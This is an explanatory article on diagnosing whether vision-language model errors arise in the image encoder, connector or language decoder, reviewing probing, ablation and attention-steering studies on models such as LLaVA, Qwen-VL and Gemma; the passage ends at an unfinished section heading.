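# Locating multimodal model errors in perception, fusion or language generation

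## What are the stages of a multimodal model, and what does it mean to blame one?

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and produces text. People use VLMs to read invoices, describe photographs, answer questions about charts and operate software from screenshots. A vision-language-action (VLA) policy is a robot controller that takes camera images and an instruction and produces movements, usually with a VLM at its core. Most VLMs are built the way *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (Harwath, Raj and colleagues, 2026) describes. Developers train an image encoder and a text-only language model separately, join the two with a small connecting network, and then train some or all of the combined model on images paired with text.

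When a multimodal model gives a wrong answer, any of its components may be at fault. Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Response Wide Shut?* that finding the weak component lets developers target their repairs. A better image encoder would not fix the error if the old one already delivered the right information and the language model did not use it.

*Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers "green" when asked the colour of a red traffic light in a photograph.

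### From pixels to the word "green"

First, software resizes the photograph and cuts it into small squares, or patches, without using a neural network. In most models of the open-weight Gemma 4 family, a patch is 16 pixels on a side. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives an example with a budget of ten vectors per image. The resized image is a grid of 2 × 4 blocks, each 48 pixels square and containing nine patches, for a total of 72 patches. The encoder processes all 72, then a pooling step merges each block's nine into one vector, so the language model receives eight vectors. Real budgets range from 70 to 1,120 vectors.

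Evidence can already be lost at this point. A distant traffic light may share a single vector with the pole and the sky, and a smaller vector budget makes this more likely. Reducing the budget can lower a model's score even when its weights stay the same. On InfographicVQA, a test of questions about infographics, the largest Gemma 4 model scores 92.0 with 1,120 vectors and 82.8 with 280.

The image encoder turns each patch into a vector. In the larger Gemma 4 encoder, each vector is a list of 1,152 numbers, and the process takes 27 layers. In each layer, an operation called attention updates every patch's vector with a weighted mix of the other patches' vectors, using weights computed from the vectors themselves. A patch can draw on patches anywhere in the image, so the vector for the lamp can reflect the housing around it and the street behind it. If the encoder has worked correctly, the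 lamp's vectors at the last layer contain information that later layers can use to identify "traffic light" and "red". The encoder never receives the question, so the question has no effect on these vectors.

The next stage is the connector, or projector, which maps the encoder's vectors into the language model's input space. In Qwen3-VL, another open-weight family, it is a two-layer network that compresses each 2 × 2 group of encoder vectors into a single vector of the width the language model expects. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the developers first trained the connector alone on about 67 billion tokens, with the encoder and language model frozen, then trained all three parts together. The connector receives no text, so it cannot match the picture to the question, but it can lose detail when it compresses four vectors into one.

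The resulting vectors are the image tokens. They enter the language decoder, the language model that writes the answer, in one sequence with the question. A text token is a word or a piece of one, and its embedding is the vector that represents it. *A failure of Imagination* (2026), a study of Qwen2.5-VL, describes the image vectors as entering the context "like the embedding of any other token". Each decoder layer then updates the vector at every position, using attention over other positions and a small network that works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every entry in its vocabulary. If "green" scores above "red", the model normally writes "green", appends it to the sequence and repeats the procedure for the next token.

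### Where the image and the question meet

Fusion is the combining of image and text information. The connector prepares it, and the decoder's attention layers carry it out, under a restriction that shapes much of what follows. A decoder writes from left to right, and each position may draw only on itself and on earlier positions. Liu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow*, write this causal mask as a matrix C with a row and a column for every token:

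C(i, j) = 0 if j ≤ i, and −∞ otherwise.

The model adds C to the raw attention scores before it turns them into weights, and a score of −∞ becomes a weight of zero.

Most VLM prompts put the image before the question, so the image tokens cannot depend on the question at any layer of the decoder, as Veikherman and colleagues point out for the two models they study. The vectors over the lamp are identical whether the user asks about its colour or about the number of cyclists. All question-specific processing happens at later positions, where the model has to pick out the lamp among hundreds of image tokens and retrieve its colour.

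*Ask Twice, Look Twice* (Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues, 2026) tested five open VLMs and found that putting the question before the image lowered accuracy in four of them, with no clear difference in Gemma-3-27B. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the earlier question did change the image tokens. Their average cosine similarity to the vectors of the same image shown alone (1 means the same direction) was 0.91 with the question last and 0.86 with the question first, and as low as 0.62 for the most affected patches. The 0.91 is below 1 only because a system prompt precedes the image in both orders. But the model's accuracy fell from 0.351 to 0.270 on NaturalBench, which gives group credit only when the model answers a whole set of related questions correctly. With the question first, peak attention to the question from the position that produces the answer was less than half as high as with the question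 last.

Some designs relax the mask. In *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, Ge, Li and Qiu (2026) train decoders that let the tokens of one image attend to each other in both directions, and Liu and colleagues list proposals that let information from later text reach the image tokens. Anyone interpreting an image token therefore has to check the mask and the order of the prompt first.

Fusion also doesn't happen at a single place in the decoder. Palacios, Basile and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction*, switched off the processing of image tokens in different ranges of layers and measured the damage on six benchmarks. Skipping the first six layers left more than 90% of normal performance. The most damaging five-layer windows were around layer 8 in LLaVA-7B, layer 12 in InternVL2-8B and layer 16 in OneVision-4B, so the "middle" layers that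 matter most differ between models. Researchers also disagree about which text positions take up the image information. *Read Together, Answer Apart* (2026) cites several studies in which it passes into the question tokens in the early-to-middle layers and from there to the answer. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) instead reports almost no transfer to the question tokens, with the information going directly to the final token and to the role tokens, which mark whose turn it is.

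Some architectures deliberately spread fusion across several layers. Qwen3-VL uses a version of a technique called DeepStack: it takes features from three depths of the encoder, passes each through its own connector and adds the results at the first three decoder layers. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares three versions of DeepStack and finds that only the original brings in extra tokens or finer resolution at the later entry points, while Qwen's later entries reuse the same grid of patches. Other models keep the image out of the text sequence. In Flamingo, an example in *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), separate cross-attention layers let text positions draw on the visual vectors. An investigator who asks whether "the connector" lost the red light may therefore have to examine four connectors, the main one and the three added by DeepStack, or a set of layers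 that acts as both connector and decoder.

### Models without an encoder, and models that move

For some recent models the division into encoder, connector and decoder is only approximate. Gemma 4 12B has no image encoder. Its larger siblings use one with 550 million parameters, but here a single matrix multiplication with 35 million parameters maps raw patches of 48 × 48 pixels into the decoder. Google's *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* describes the language model as taking over the visual processing. Harwath and colleagues tested whether part of the decoder acts as an image encoder. The model reads text before images, so its image tokens could in principle depend on the text from the first layer on. The researchers ran 797 photographs with no caption, a matching caption and mismatched captions, and compared the image tokens at each layer. The tokens stayed almost the same across these conditions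 up to layer 12 of 48, then diverged quickly. Roughly the first quarter of the decoder therefore behaves like an image encoder, but the same weights also process text there, and that quarter can't be removed and tested separately.

A VLA policy adds a stage at the output end, where it produces movement. In some policies the language decoder writes the movement as tokens, each standing for a small change in the arm's position or the gripper's opening. In others a separate action network reads the decoder's vectors and produces continuous motor commands. Either kind of policy can represent the right block in its internal vectors and still send the arm to the wrong place. There is also no sentence to compare with the picture, so if a robot told to pick up the red block closes its gripper on the green one, an observer has to infer whether the policy confused the colours, misread the instruction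 or aimed badly.

### One wrong answer, three descriptions

A *representation failure* is an error caused by the absence of the needed visual evidence from the model's internal vectors. In the street scene, glare or a coarse patch grid may mean that the vectors over the lamp don't distinguish red from green. A *utilisation failure* is an error made even though the evidence is present. For example, the vectors over the lamp encode "red", but the answer position draws on a different lamp further down the road, or the decoder's bias towards "green", learned from text, outweighs the image.

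A *perception error* is a wrong statement about what the image shows, judged from the output alone, whichever component caused it. "The light is green" is a perception error in both of the cases just described. If a model correctly reports a red light and then advises the driver to go, that is a reasoning error. Because perception errors can have different causes, a high number of them on a benchmark does not by itself show that the image encoder is weak.

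Veikherman and colleagues give the distinction between the two internal failures a formal shape. For an input X, let φ equal 1 if the model's representations contain enough signal to support the correct answer, and 0 if they do not. The quantity of interest is then

μ = P(φ = 1 | the model's answer is wrong),

the share of errors that are utilisation failures. Nobody can observe φ directly, and the word "green" on the screen is compatible with either value, so every figure for μ (theirs puts most errors of two models on the utilisation side) is an estimate that depends on the instrument.

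Which stage gets blamed also depends on where the investigator measures. "Internal vectors" can mean the encoder's output, the connector's output or the image tokens at some layer of the decoder. If the encoder captures the red light but the connector loses it, an investigator who examines the encoder will find the evidence and one who examines the image tokens will not, so they will classify the same error differently. Chandhok and colleagues guard against this by testing the encoder, the connector and the decoder's output separately.

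### Three senses of blame

The difficulty predates VLMs. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) studied an image-captioning system with distinct components and observed that errors can spread, grow or disappear as they pass through such a pipeline. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021) describes one case from that study, in which the system captioned a photograph "A blender sitting on top of a cake". The visual detector had reported, with low confidence, a blender that wasn't there. The language model combined the detected words into a plausible sentence, but ranked it only 108th among 500 candidates. The ranker chose that sentence despite the detector's low confidence. Every component contributed to the error, and which one is to blame depends on how "blame" is defined.

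Blaming a stage can mean identifying it as the first one whose output is wrong. In the cake example, that is the detector. This requires a standard of correctness for each stage. The old pipeline had one because its intermediate outputs were words that a person could check. A VLM's intermediate outputs are vectors, and a person can't tell by looking at 1,152 numbers whether they are wrong about a traffic light.

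Blaming a stage can also mean that correcting it would fix the answer. *ReCast* (2026) makes this precise for software agents. It replaces one action in a failed run with a corrected one, keeps everything before it, and runs the rest again. If the run now succeeds, that action was a decisive error, and the earliest decisive error is the root cause. *HPFA* (2026) also chooses the earliest such error among steps of reasoning, since several later steps might also have been repairable. In a VLM, this procedure would swap in corrected vectors at one stage and let the later stages run.

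The analogy is imperfect because correcting a stage can fix the answer even if that stage was not at fault. For example, an experimenter could replace the encoder's vectors with those from a close-up in which the red lamp fills the frame. The answer might well change to "red" even if the original vectors already contained the colour in a form that the decoder failed to pick up. A rule that always picks the earliest stage whose correction fixes the answer will therefore tend to blame the encoder. Conversely, *ReCast* warns that the steps it does not select may still contain errors.

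An engineer may simply want to find the stage that is easiest to repair. Nushi and colleagues had people simulate a fix to one component at a time and measured how much the whole system improved. This estimates the benefit of each repair, but not the effort it takes. The easiest repair can be outside the component that fails. In the question-first experiments, the decoder's answer position made too little use of the question, but Abhinandan and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by repeating the question after the image, without changing the decoder.

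These senses call for different evidence, most of which comes from three kinds of tool. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal vectors to test whether information such as the colour of the lamp can be read from them. An ablation removes, blocks or freezes part of a model or its input to see what changes. For example, Palacios and colleagues cut the attention from text positions to image tokens. A component swap replaces one part and holds the rest fixed. Ge and colleagues did this by training the same decoder on the same data twice, once with raw patches passed through a single linear layer and once with a frozen, pretrained image encoder in front.

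## Does the image encoder hold the answer that the model gets wrong?

Suppose a VLM receives a photograph of a beagle and answers "basset hound". Researchers usually use linear probing to find out whether the encoder's vectors distinguish the two breeds. They train the same kind of simple classifier on the output of each stage and compare its accuracy with that of the model's written answers.

### How stage-by-stage probing works

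The researchers freeze the model, run a set of labelled images through it and save the vectors that each stage produces. One image yields hundreds of vectors, x₁ to x_N, so a common first step is to average them:

z = (x₁ + … + x_N) / N.

The probe computes one score for each class, s = Wz + b, and predicts the class with the highest score. Training changes only W and b. The researchers train a separate probe on the encoder, connector and decoder outputs, then test each one on images held out from training. If the encoder probe predicts the breed correctly in 90% of new photographs and the model does so in 30%, the encoder's output usually contained the breed in a form the probe could use, and the researchers look for the error in the later stages.

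The probe has to be simple because a large enough network could learn to identify the breed from the photograph's raw pixels, and its success would reveal nothing about the encoder. A linear probe can only draw flat boundaries between groups of vectors, so when it identifies the breed correctly, the encoder's vectors are already largely grouped by breed.

Even a small probe may learn part of the task itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a way to measure this for text models. Its probes predicted each word's part of speech from the vectors of the language model ELMo. For the control task, every word in the vocabulary got a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could succeed only by memorising the labels. The paper defines *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control.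 A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe gained almost nothing on the real task and was much better at memorising, so its high score is weaker evidence about the vectors. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that this kind of control is a task for a pure memoriser, because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always keeps one label in the control.

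Image studies often use a cruder control, shuffling the labels among the images. Chandhok and colleagues did this for LLaVA-NEXT, a 2024 VLM. On fine-grained recognition, the shuffled probes scored between 4.7% and 6.1% at the three stages, which is about chance. This makes a leak between training and test images unlikely, but it does not measure how much the probe can learn by itself. Shuffled labels follow no rule that carries over to a new photograph, so even a very powerful probe would score near chance.

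### Where the accuracy drops

Chandhok and colleagues tested seven models released from 2021 to 2024. CLIP, ALBEF and CoCa match images with text and have no language decoder. BLIP-2, InstructBLIP, LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NEXT write answers, so the researchers could probe every stage of these models and score the answers. The table below gives the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B in per cent.

| Task | Encoder probe | Connector probe | Decoder-output probe | Text answer |
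|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse recognition (dog, cat, …) | 98.0 | 97.5 | 92.8 | 93.6 |
| Fine-grained recognition (dog breeds, bird species) | 92.1 | 88.0 | 30.0 | 27.3 |
| Counting one to four objects | 93.0 | 94.0 | 81.0 | 81.0 |
| Spatial relations (left, right, above, below) | 50.2 | 51.0 | 61.0 | 63.0 |

Between the encoder and the text output, accuracy drops by a few points for coarse recognition but by far more for fine-grained recognition, with nearly all of the fine-grained loss occurring after the connector. The other VLMs behave similarly. LLaVA-NEXT falls from 90.2% at the encoder to 24.5% in text, and InstructBLIP from 92.9% to 12.5%. A larger decoder narrows the gap but doesn't close it. On dog breeds, LLaVA-NEXT's text accuracy rises from 31.0% with 7 billion parameters to 49.4% with 34 billion, while the encoder probe stays at 90–91%.

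Chandhok and colleagues take this as evidence against the view that weak encoders cause most basic visual errors. They suspect the fine-tuning data is the cause. Only 0.17% of LLaVA's 665,000 fine-tuning samples concern dog breeds, so the decoder had few chances to learn which vectors go with which breed names. This is a conjecture, but it fits the much better results on everyday categories.

In counting, accuracy also drops from the encoder probe to the model's text answer, but by less. LLaVA-1.5-7B loses 12 points, and BLIP-2 falls from 96.6% to 25.0%, which is chance level. The images come from PaintSkills, a synthetic dataset with at most four objects to count, so the high encoder scores may not carry over to images of a crowded street.

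On spatial relations, the pattern reverses for LLaVA-1.5 but not for the other VLMs. Encoder probes score between 47% and 50.5% for all seven models, where guessing would give 25%. LLaVA-1.5's text answers are better than its encoder probe by 13 points in the 7B version and by more than 23 in the 13B version, which reaches 74.0%. The other VLMs' text answers score between 25.0% and 37.6%. Chandhok and colleagues conclude that the encoder loses the arrangement of the objects and that LLaVA-1.5's decoder makes up for part of the loss because about 35% of the model's fine-tuning data concerns spatial arrangement.

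That conclusion can't be quite right. The decoder gets all its information about the image from the encoder's vectors. It could guess from patterns in language, but Vicuna, a language model that the researchers tested without any image, scored 25.6% on the same questions. If the 13B model answers 74.0% correctly, the vectors must contain enough information to answer at least that many, even though the probe failed to extract it.

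### What the probe gets that the model does not

The probe and the model are tested under different conditions. The probe is trained on labelled examples of every class and can output only those classes, while the model gets the list of classes in its prompt but no examples. This matters a great deal for fine-grained recognition, because the probe can classify a beagle without having learned the word "beagle". It only learns that one group of vectors has label 7 and another has label 8, whereas the model has to connect the vectors with names that it learned elsewhere.

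Two other results from Chandhok and colleagues help show how much of the gap comes from the encoder probe's labelled examples. The probe on the decoder's output also had labelled examples but scored only 30.0% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, so labels alone don't recover the answer at that stage. CLIP can classify images without labelled examples from the test datasets, by picking the class whose name, in a phrase such as "a photo of a …", best matches the image. It reaches 77.5% on the dogs and birds this way, against 94.5% for a probe on its encoder. Labelled examples therefore add about 17 points for CLIP, far less than the 65 points between LLaVA-1.5's encoder probe and its text. CLIP was trained to match images with captions and LLaVA's decoder was not, but the comparison shows that vectors of this type can lead to the right names without a special classifier.

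In the spatial test, the probe may be the one at a disadvantage. The model reads a question such as "What is the spatial location of dog relative to cat?", but the probe receives only the averaged image vector, which doesn't specify which animal is the reference. A classifier that could tell side-by-side pairs from stacked ones but had to guess the direction would score about 50%, and the encoder probes scored very close to that. This doesn't prove that the missing question caused the low scores, but that explanation is simpler than the encoder having lost the spatial arrangement.

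### Averaging can hide what the patches contain

Averaging also limits the probe because it receives one blend of the entire picture, while the decoder can attend to individual image tokens. Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan (2026) measured how much this matters in *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models*. They froze one encoder, SigLIP, which turns an image into 729 vectors, and changed only how the probe read them.

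Each synthetic image contained one small target, such as a red triangle, among 10 to 50 other objects. Some of these shared the target's colour and others its shape, so the probe had to find the two properties in the same place. The researchers made edited copies that changed the target but kept the overall mix of colours and shapes. A pair counted as correct only if the probe classified both the original and the copy correctly. Guessing would succeed in 2.8% of pairs.

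A probe on the average of all vectors scored 3.5%. A probe that learned a weight for each patch, and so could focus on a few, scored 93.5%. A privileged probe, which is given information the model lacks, averaged only the vectors at the target's annotated location and scored 99.3%. The encoder was identical in all three cases. With no other objects in the image, every probe scored at least 99.6%.

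The arithmetic of averaging accounts for the collapse. If an edit to the target changes M of the N patch vectors, by Δx on average, the averaged vector changes by only

Δz ≈ (M / N) Δx.

If a target touches only four of 729 patches, averaging over all the patches leaves about half a per cent of its effect. All the irrelevant objects also change the average. By the researchers' measure, the averaged vector varied 7 to 15 times as much with irrelevant changes as with changes to the target.

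The differences on photographs are smaller but in the same direction. The probes had to answer two questions about each image correctly, such as the colour of the upper animal and the colour of the lower one. The averaged probe scored 4.3%, barely above the 2.3% of a probe given only the questions. A probe that used the question to choose its patches scored 17.0%, and the privileged probe scored 33.0%. Michalkiewicz and colleagues attribute much of the remaining error to noisy boxes and ambiguous colour names, so 33.0% is a poor estimate of how often the encoder holds the colour.

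The same dilution may affect the older results. When Chandhok and colleagues blacked out the backgrounds of photographs, LLaVA-NEXT's encoder probe improved from 77.5% to 88.3%, while its text answers improved by only about five points. This is consistent with dilution, because an averaged probe should benefit most from an empty background.

### Arrows in diagrams

Diagrams are a harder test than dog breeds because the answer often depends on how several things connect. In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) generated diagrams of five lettered nodes joined by arrows and asked about 11 properties. These covered single nodes (such as their colour), the arrow between nodes A and B, and counts over the whole diagram. Their main model, Qwen3-VL-8B, named the colour of node A correctly 95.5% of the time. It gave the direction of the arrow between A and B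 correctly 53.9% of the time and recognised a two-step path from A to B in 55.9%, where chance is 50%. The three other models they tested did no better on direction.

The researchers tested the vector at each patch position separately, rather than averaging the vectors, at every layer of the encoder and the decoder. Some pilot probes scored 100% on the colour of node A because they output the colour of whatever lay under the patch, whether or not it was node A. The researchers added training diagrams in which the target was missing, labelled "absent", and the shortcut disappeared. A shuffled-label control would not have revealed the shortcut, because the patch colour did predict the label.

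Node properties and counts became easier to read in the deeper layers of the encoder. Node colour was clearest near the node itself, while counts were readable almost everywhere, including the blank background. In LLaVA-1.5, however, even the properties of a single node were easier to read from background patches than from the node's own patches. A probe applied only to the annotated object could therefore miss information the encoder has moved to other patches.

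For edge properties, the encoder probes stayed near chance at every layer. Yet Qwen3-VL-8B correctly answered 80.6% of questions about an edge's colour, where chance was 12.5%. The encoder's output must have contained the colour, even though a linear probe could not read it from any single patch. A patch in the middle of a line shows the line's colour but not the letters of the two nodes it joins. Yoshida and colleagues warn that their method detects only what a linear probe can read, and that a signal may be nonlinear or spread over several positions. Inside the decoder, accuracy on most properties rose sharply at the words in the question that name the nodes, where the model can combine evidence from several patches.

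The researchers also checked whether the model uses the information the probes find. At the encoder's last layer, they took the patches where the probes succeeded and replaced their vectors with an uninformative average. Accuracy on node shape fell 55.7 points further than when they replaced the same number of random patches. The test could show little about arrow direction and paths, since the model's accuracy on those was already close to chance.

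Yoshida and colleagues conclude that the model has usable signals even for arrows and paths but fails to turn them into answers. Their evidence for this is uneven. They count any probe that beats chance as successful, and their layer-by-layer scores use the best of many patch positions, which favours lucky ones. On the other hand, the probe can lose points by choosing the "absent" option, which works against it. But for two-step paths, they describe the probes on the question's words as only slightly above the 50% threshold, and the model itself scores 55.9%, so there is hardly a gap to explain. In a repetition with flowcharts, the probes beat chance on every property, including in the encoder, while the model scored 50.0% on both direction and paths.

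### Coloured blocks and the size of the training set

Another 2026 experiment shows how much a conclusion about an encoder can change when only the probe changes. Researchers tested 16 VLMs on objects made of 10 to 15 coloured blocks, each shown from two opposite sides. Models fell furthest behind people when asked to count the blocks of each colour, with an answer marked correct only if every count was right. People answered correctly 93.3% of the time, the best model 7.2%, and Qwen3.5-27B 3.0%.

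The researchers first probed 14 frozen encoders, ten of them from the VLMs in the test. They averaged the patch vectors of each view and compared the results with 1,000 rounds of shuffled labels. In the six encoders for which they give detailed results, overall quantities were easy to read, with a rank correlation of 0.87 to 0.93 between the predicted and true number of visible floors. For mirror symmetry, most encoders did no better than the shuffled labels. No encoder's probe recovered the full set of colour counts for more than 3.5% of objects. On these results alone, the encoders and the models seem to have the same weakness.

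Then the researchers trained new probes on 800 additional objects. These are the results for the encoder of Qwen3.5-27B:

| Way of reading the encoder | All colour counts correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Averaged vectors, about 80 training objects | 1.5 |
| Averaged vectors, 900 training objects | 21.0 |
| Learned attention over patches, 800 training objects | 61.7 |
| Separate contribution from each patch, then summed, 800 training objects | 77.0 |

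The neural probes in the last two rows used another 100 objects to decide when to stop training, so they had the same 900 objects available. Their scores are far above the model's 3.0%, but an investigator who saw only the first row would have blamed the encoder. The attention probe's accuracy was still rising as the training set grew from 200 to 400 to 800 objects, so it had not reached its limit. The best design also depends on the encoder. For Gemma4-31B, the order was reversed, with attention recovering 44.7% and summing 37.3%. The researchers therefore treat a low score from an averaged probe as limited recovery, not as proof that the information is absent.

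These probes were trained on hundreds of labelled examples of this exact task, but the model was not. The researchers removed that advantage by training Qwen3.5-27B's language model on the same 800 objects while keeping its encoder and connector frozen. Its accuracy rose to 68.6%. For this task, then, the frozen encoder supplied enough information for most answers, but the model had not learned to use it before this training.

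### What encoders carry well

The evidence that the encoder holds the answer is strongest for the kind of object in a picture and for fine distinctions between similar kinds, such as dog breeds. Even an averaged linear probe succeeds on these, so when one of these older VLMs names the wrong breed, its encoder is unlikely to be the cause. Encoder features also preserve small counts of separate, clearly drawn objects well. Counting is harder in photographs. *SAVERA* (2026) probed frozen encoder features on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and reached a balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over classes) of only 57.4% for counting.

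When an image contains many objects, a property of one of them, such as the colour of a particular triangle, is often present in the individual patch vectors but lost in their average. Recovering it requires finding the right patches. The VLM's decoder can do this in principle, so a probe on the averaged vector is a poor guide to what information the decoder could have used.

Spatial relations are the weakest case for encoders, though not as weak as the early probes suggested. The encoder probe in *SAVERA* reached a balanced accuracy of 76.1% on relations between objects, higher than on counting, and LLaVA-1.5-13B's text answers imply that its encoder also preserves much of the arrangement. It is less certain that encoders preserve the direction of an arrow or a path through several nodes, because the probes that beat chance did so by small or unclear margins. The researchers did not retest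 the mirror symmetry of a block object with the larger training set that had made the colour-counting probe succeed, so a missing signal and an inadequate probe remain equally possible.

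## How many errors come from evidence that is encoded but not used?

A gap between an encoder probe and a model's answers describes a whole test set, so it doesn't show what went wrong in the particular cases where the model wrote "green" when the light was red. Veikherman and colleagues examine only the errors, to estimate μ, the share that are utilisation failures.

No dataset labels a model's vectors as sufficient or insufficient for "red", so the researchers put a probe M in place of φ, the hidden marker of whether the evidence is present. Given an image and a candidate answer, M outputs 1 if it finds evidence for that answer and 0 if it doesn't. They run M on every error, with the correct answer as the candidate, and compute

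estimated μ = (errors in which M finds evidence for the correct answer) / (all errors).

M was trained on annotations of what objects look like because there were no examples of φ to train on. M can therefore respond to a misleading cue or miss evidence that is present.

### Reading words out of image tokens

The probe, called VELens, builds on a technique called the logit lens. A decoder normally converts a vector into scores for every word in its vocabulary only after the last layer. The logit lens applies the same conversion at earlier layers. *PatchLens* (2026) describes the result as an approximation that shows what information is present in a vector, but not what the model will say or what it uses internally. In one example from Veikherman and colleagues, image tokens over a plate gave uninformative words in LLaVA's early layers, then "plate", "white" and "round" from the middle layers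 onward.

For the red traffic light, the procedure starts with the image tokens inside the box that an annotator drew around the light. At each decoder layer l, the researchers project each of these tokens, k, into the vocabulary and rank all the entries. They then compare "red" with the rival colours, allowing for capital letters and leading spaces:

s_l(k) = (rivals ranked below "red") / (all rivals).

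If "red" outranks eight of ten rival colours, the score is 0.8, whether "red" is the fifth entry in the whole vocabulary or the five-thousandth. Averaging the scores over the tokens in the box gives one number per layer, S_l. A logistic regression combines the layers:

p = σ(b + w₁S₁ + … + w_L S_L),

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. If p reaches a threshold, the probe reports evidence for "red". Combining layers matters because no single depth works for everything. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, material was easy to read in early layers, while colour rose sharply near the end.

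The logit lens uses the decoder's output step, which is built to predict the next word, so it may return a likely continuation of what a token encodes instead of the encoded content. *LatentLens* (2026) gives the example of an image token for the printed word "couch", from which the logit lens reads "potato". Comparing only rival colour words reduces this known problem, but the lens can still miss information that the token encodes.

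The model must connect "red" with the traffic light, so evidence for "red" somewhere in the picture isn't enough. M outputs 1 only if a second probe also finds evidence for the object. One version of this probe ranks the object's name against the whole vocabulary and is trained to distinguish the inside of the box from the outside. Another measures how strongly the object's name in the question attends to the box, corrected for the box's size.

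The photographs come from Visual Attributes in the Wild, a dataset that records which attributes each object has and lacks. The researchers used 6,074 images, averaging over 17 objects each, and asked the model multiple-choice questions about 11 colours, 15 materials and 5 shapes. They trained one attribute regression per value, using objects that have the value as positive examples and objects that lack it as negative ones.

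They report quality as ROC-AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. The attribute probe reached 0.97 for colour, 0.97 for material and 0.91 for shape on LLaVA-1.6-7B, and 0.94, 0.94 and 0.87 on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. An ordinary linear probe on the full vectors came close on Qwen (0.92, 0.94 and 0.86), so the results there don't depend on the vocabulary trick. For objects, the attention version beat the ranking version, with 1.00 against 0.90 on LLaVA and 0.96 against 0.81 on Qwen. The best combination uses ranking for the attribute and attention for the object, and scores 0.95 on LLaVA and 0.91 on Qwen.

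That pairing can misclassify failures to use encoded evidence. Attention from the question to the box is part of how the model uses the image. If that attention misses the traffic light, the object probe may detect no evidence, and the error then counts as a representation failure even when the image tokens over the lamp encode "red". This would lower the estimate of μ.

### Bounds for an imperfect probe

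The combined probe found evidence in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. To limit how far the probe's own mistakes could distort these figures, the researchers edited the images in two ways that should leave the correct answer unchanged. They strengthened the evidence by blurring everything outside the object's box. They weakened it by adding random noise inside the box, replacing each pixel value I with

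√(1 − λ) · I + √λ · ε,

where ε is Gaussian noise. They chose λ = 0.3, or "30% noise", because the object remained recognisable at that level. At 90% it was largely destroyed.

Let d be the share of errors in which the probe finds evidence in the original image, and n = 1 − d the share in which it finds none. Let d₊ be the detection rate for the same errors after strengthening, and n₋ the non-detection rate after weakening. The theorem is

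1 − n / n₋ ≤ μ ≤ d / d₊.

It rests on an assumption that the paper calls *probe dominance*, which has two parts:

- When the original representations do contain the evidence, the probe detects it at least as often as it detects evidence in the strengthened images.
- When they lack it, the probe finds nothing at least as often as it finds nothing in the weakened images.

The proof of the lower bound takes two lines. Non-detections come from both kinds of error, so

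n = P(M = 0 | φ = 1) · μ + P(M = 0 | φ = 0) · (1 − μ).

The first term can't be negative, and by assumption the second is at least n₋(1 − μ). So n ≥ n₋(1 − μ), which rearranges to the lower bound. The same argument applied to detections gives the upper bound.

In the LLaVA experiment that varied the noise, the probe detected evidence in 86.5% of the original errors with clean images, 88.8% with blurred surroundings and 10.4% with 90% noise. The clean and blurred figures give an upper bound of 86.5 / 88.8 = 97.4%, which Veikherman and colleagues acknowledge is uninformative because the blur helps too little. At 90% noise, the correct answer can no longer be recovered from the image, so this condition is not a legitimate way to weaken the evidence, and the lower bound it would give, 1 − 13.5 / 89.6 = 84.9%, is not valid.

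The published bounds use 30% noise. The non-detection rates in the table below are back-calculated from the published estimates and bounds.

| | LLaVA-1.6-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors with detected evidence, d | 84.4% | 70.0% |
| Errors without, n | 15.6% | 30.0% |
| Implied non-detection at 30% noise, n₋ | about 69% | about 77% |
| Lower bound, 1 − n / n₋ | 77.5% | 61.0% |

The lower bound can also be interpreted by assuming that the probe never misses evidence but falsely detects it in a fraction f of the representation failures. Then μ = (d − f) / (1 − f), and any missed evidence would only raise μ. For LLaVA, the published bound corresponds to an f of about 31%. If f were 60%, for example, the bound would fall to 61%, and at 84.4% it would be zero.

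So the bound depends on the claim that weakened images produce at least as many false alarms as real representation failures do. One reason to believe this is that the object is still recognisable at 30% noise, so some of the detections in weakened images are probably correct, and counting them all as false alarms is cautious. But the claim can't be tested, because that would require knowing φ.

### Turning up attention to the object

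If the evidence is present but the decoder fails to use it, directing the decoder to it should correct some answers. The researchers tried this by adding a constant α to the raw attention scores from every question token to every image token in the object's box, at all layers and heads. With α = 2, this multiplies the weight of those tokens by about 7.4 before the model rescales all the weights to sum to one. They chose this strength based on how many correct answers it made wrong, which was 4.74%, compared with 3.26% at α = 1 and 9.99% at α = 3.

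The intervention corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probe had detected evidence and 12% of the others. A higher rate in the first group is expected if the diagnosis is right, and it is the best sign that the probe's results are somewhat related to the model's behaviour. But errors with detected evidence may involve larger or clearer objects, which would be easier to correct anyway. More attention can't supply missing evidence, so some corrections in the second group may be lucky changes among a short list of options, and others may be cases in which the probe missed the evidence. About three quarters of the errors with detected evidence stayed wrong, perhaps because the intervention is crude or because the decoder can't use the information that the probe detects.

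### What could make the probe fire wrongly

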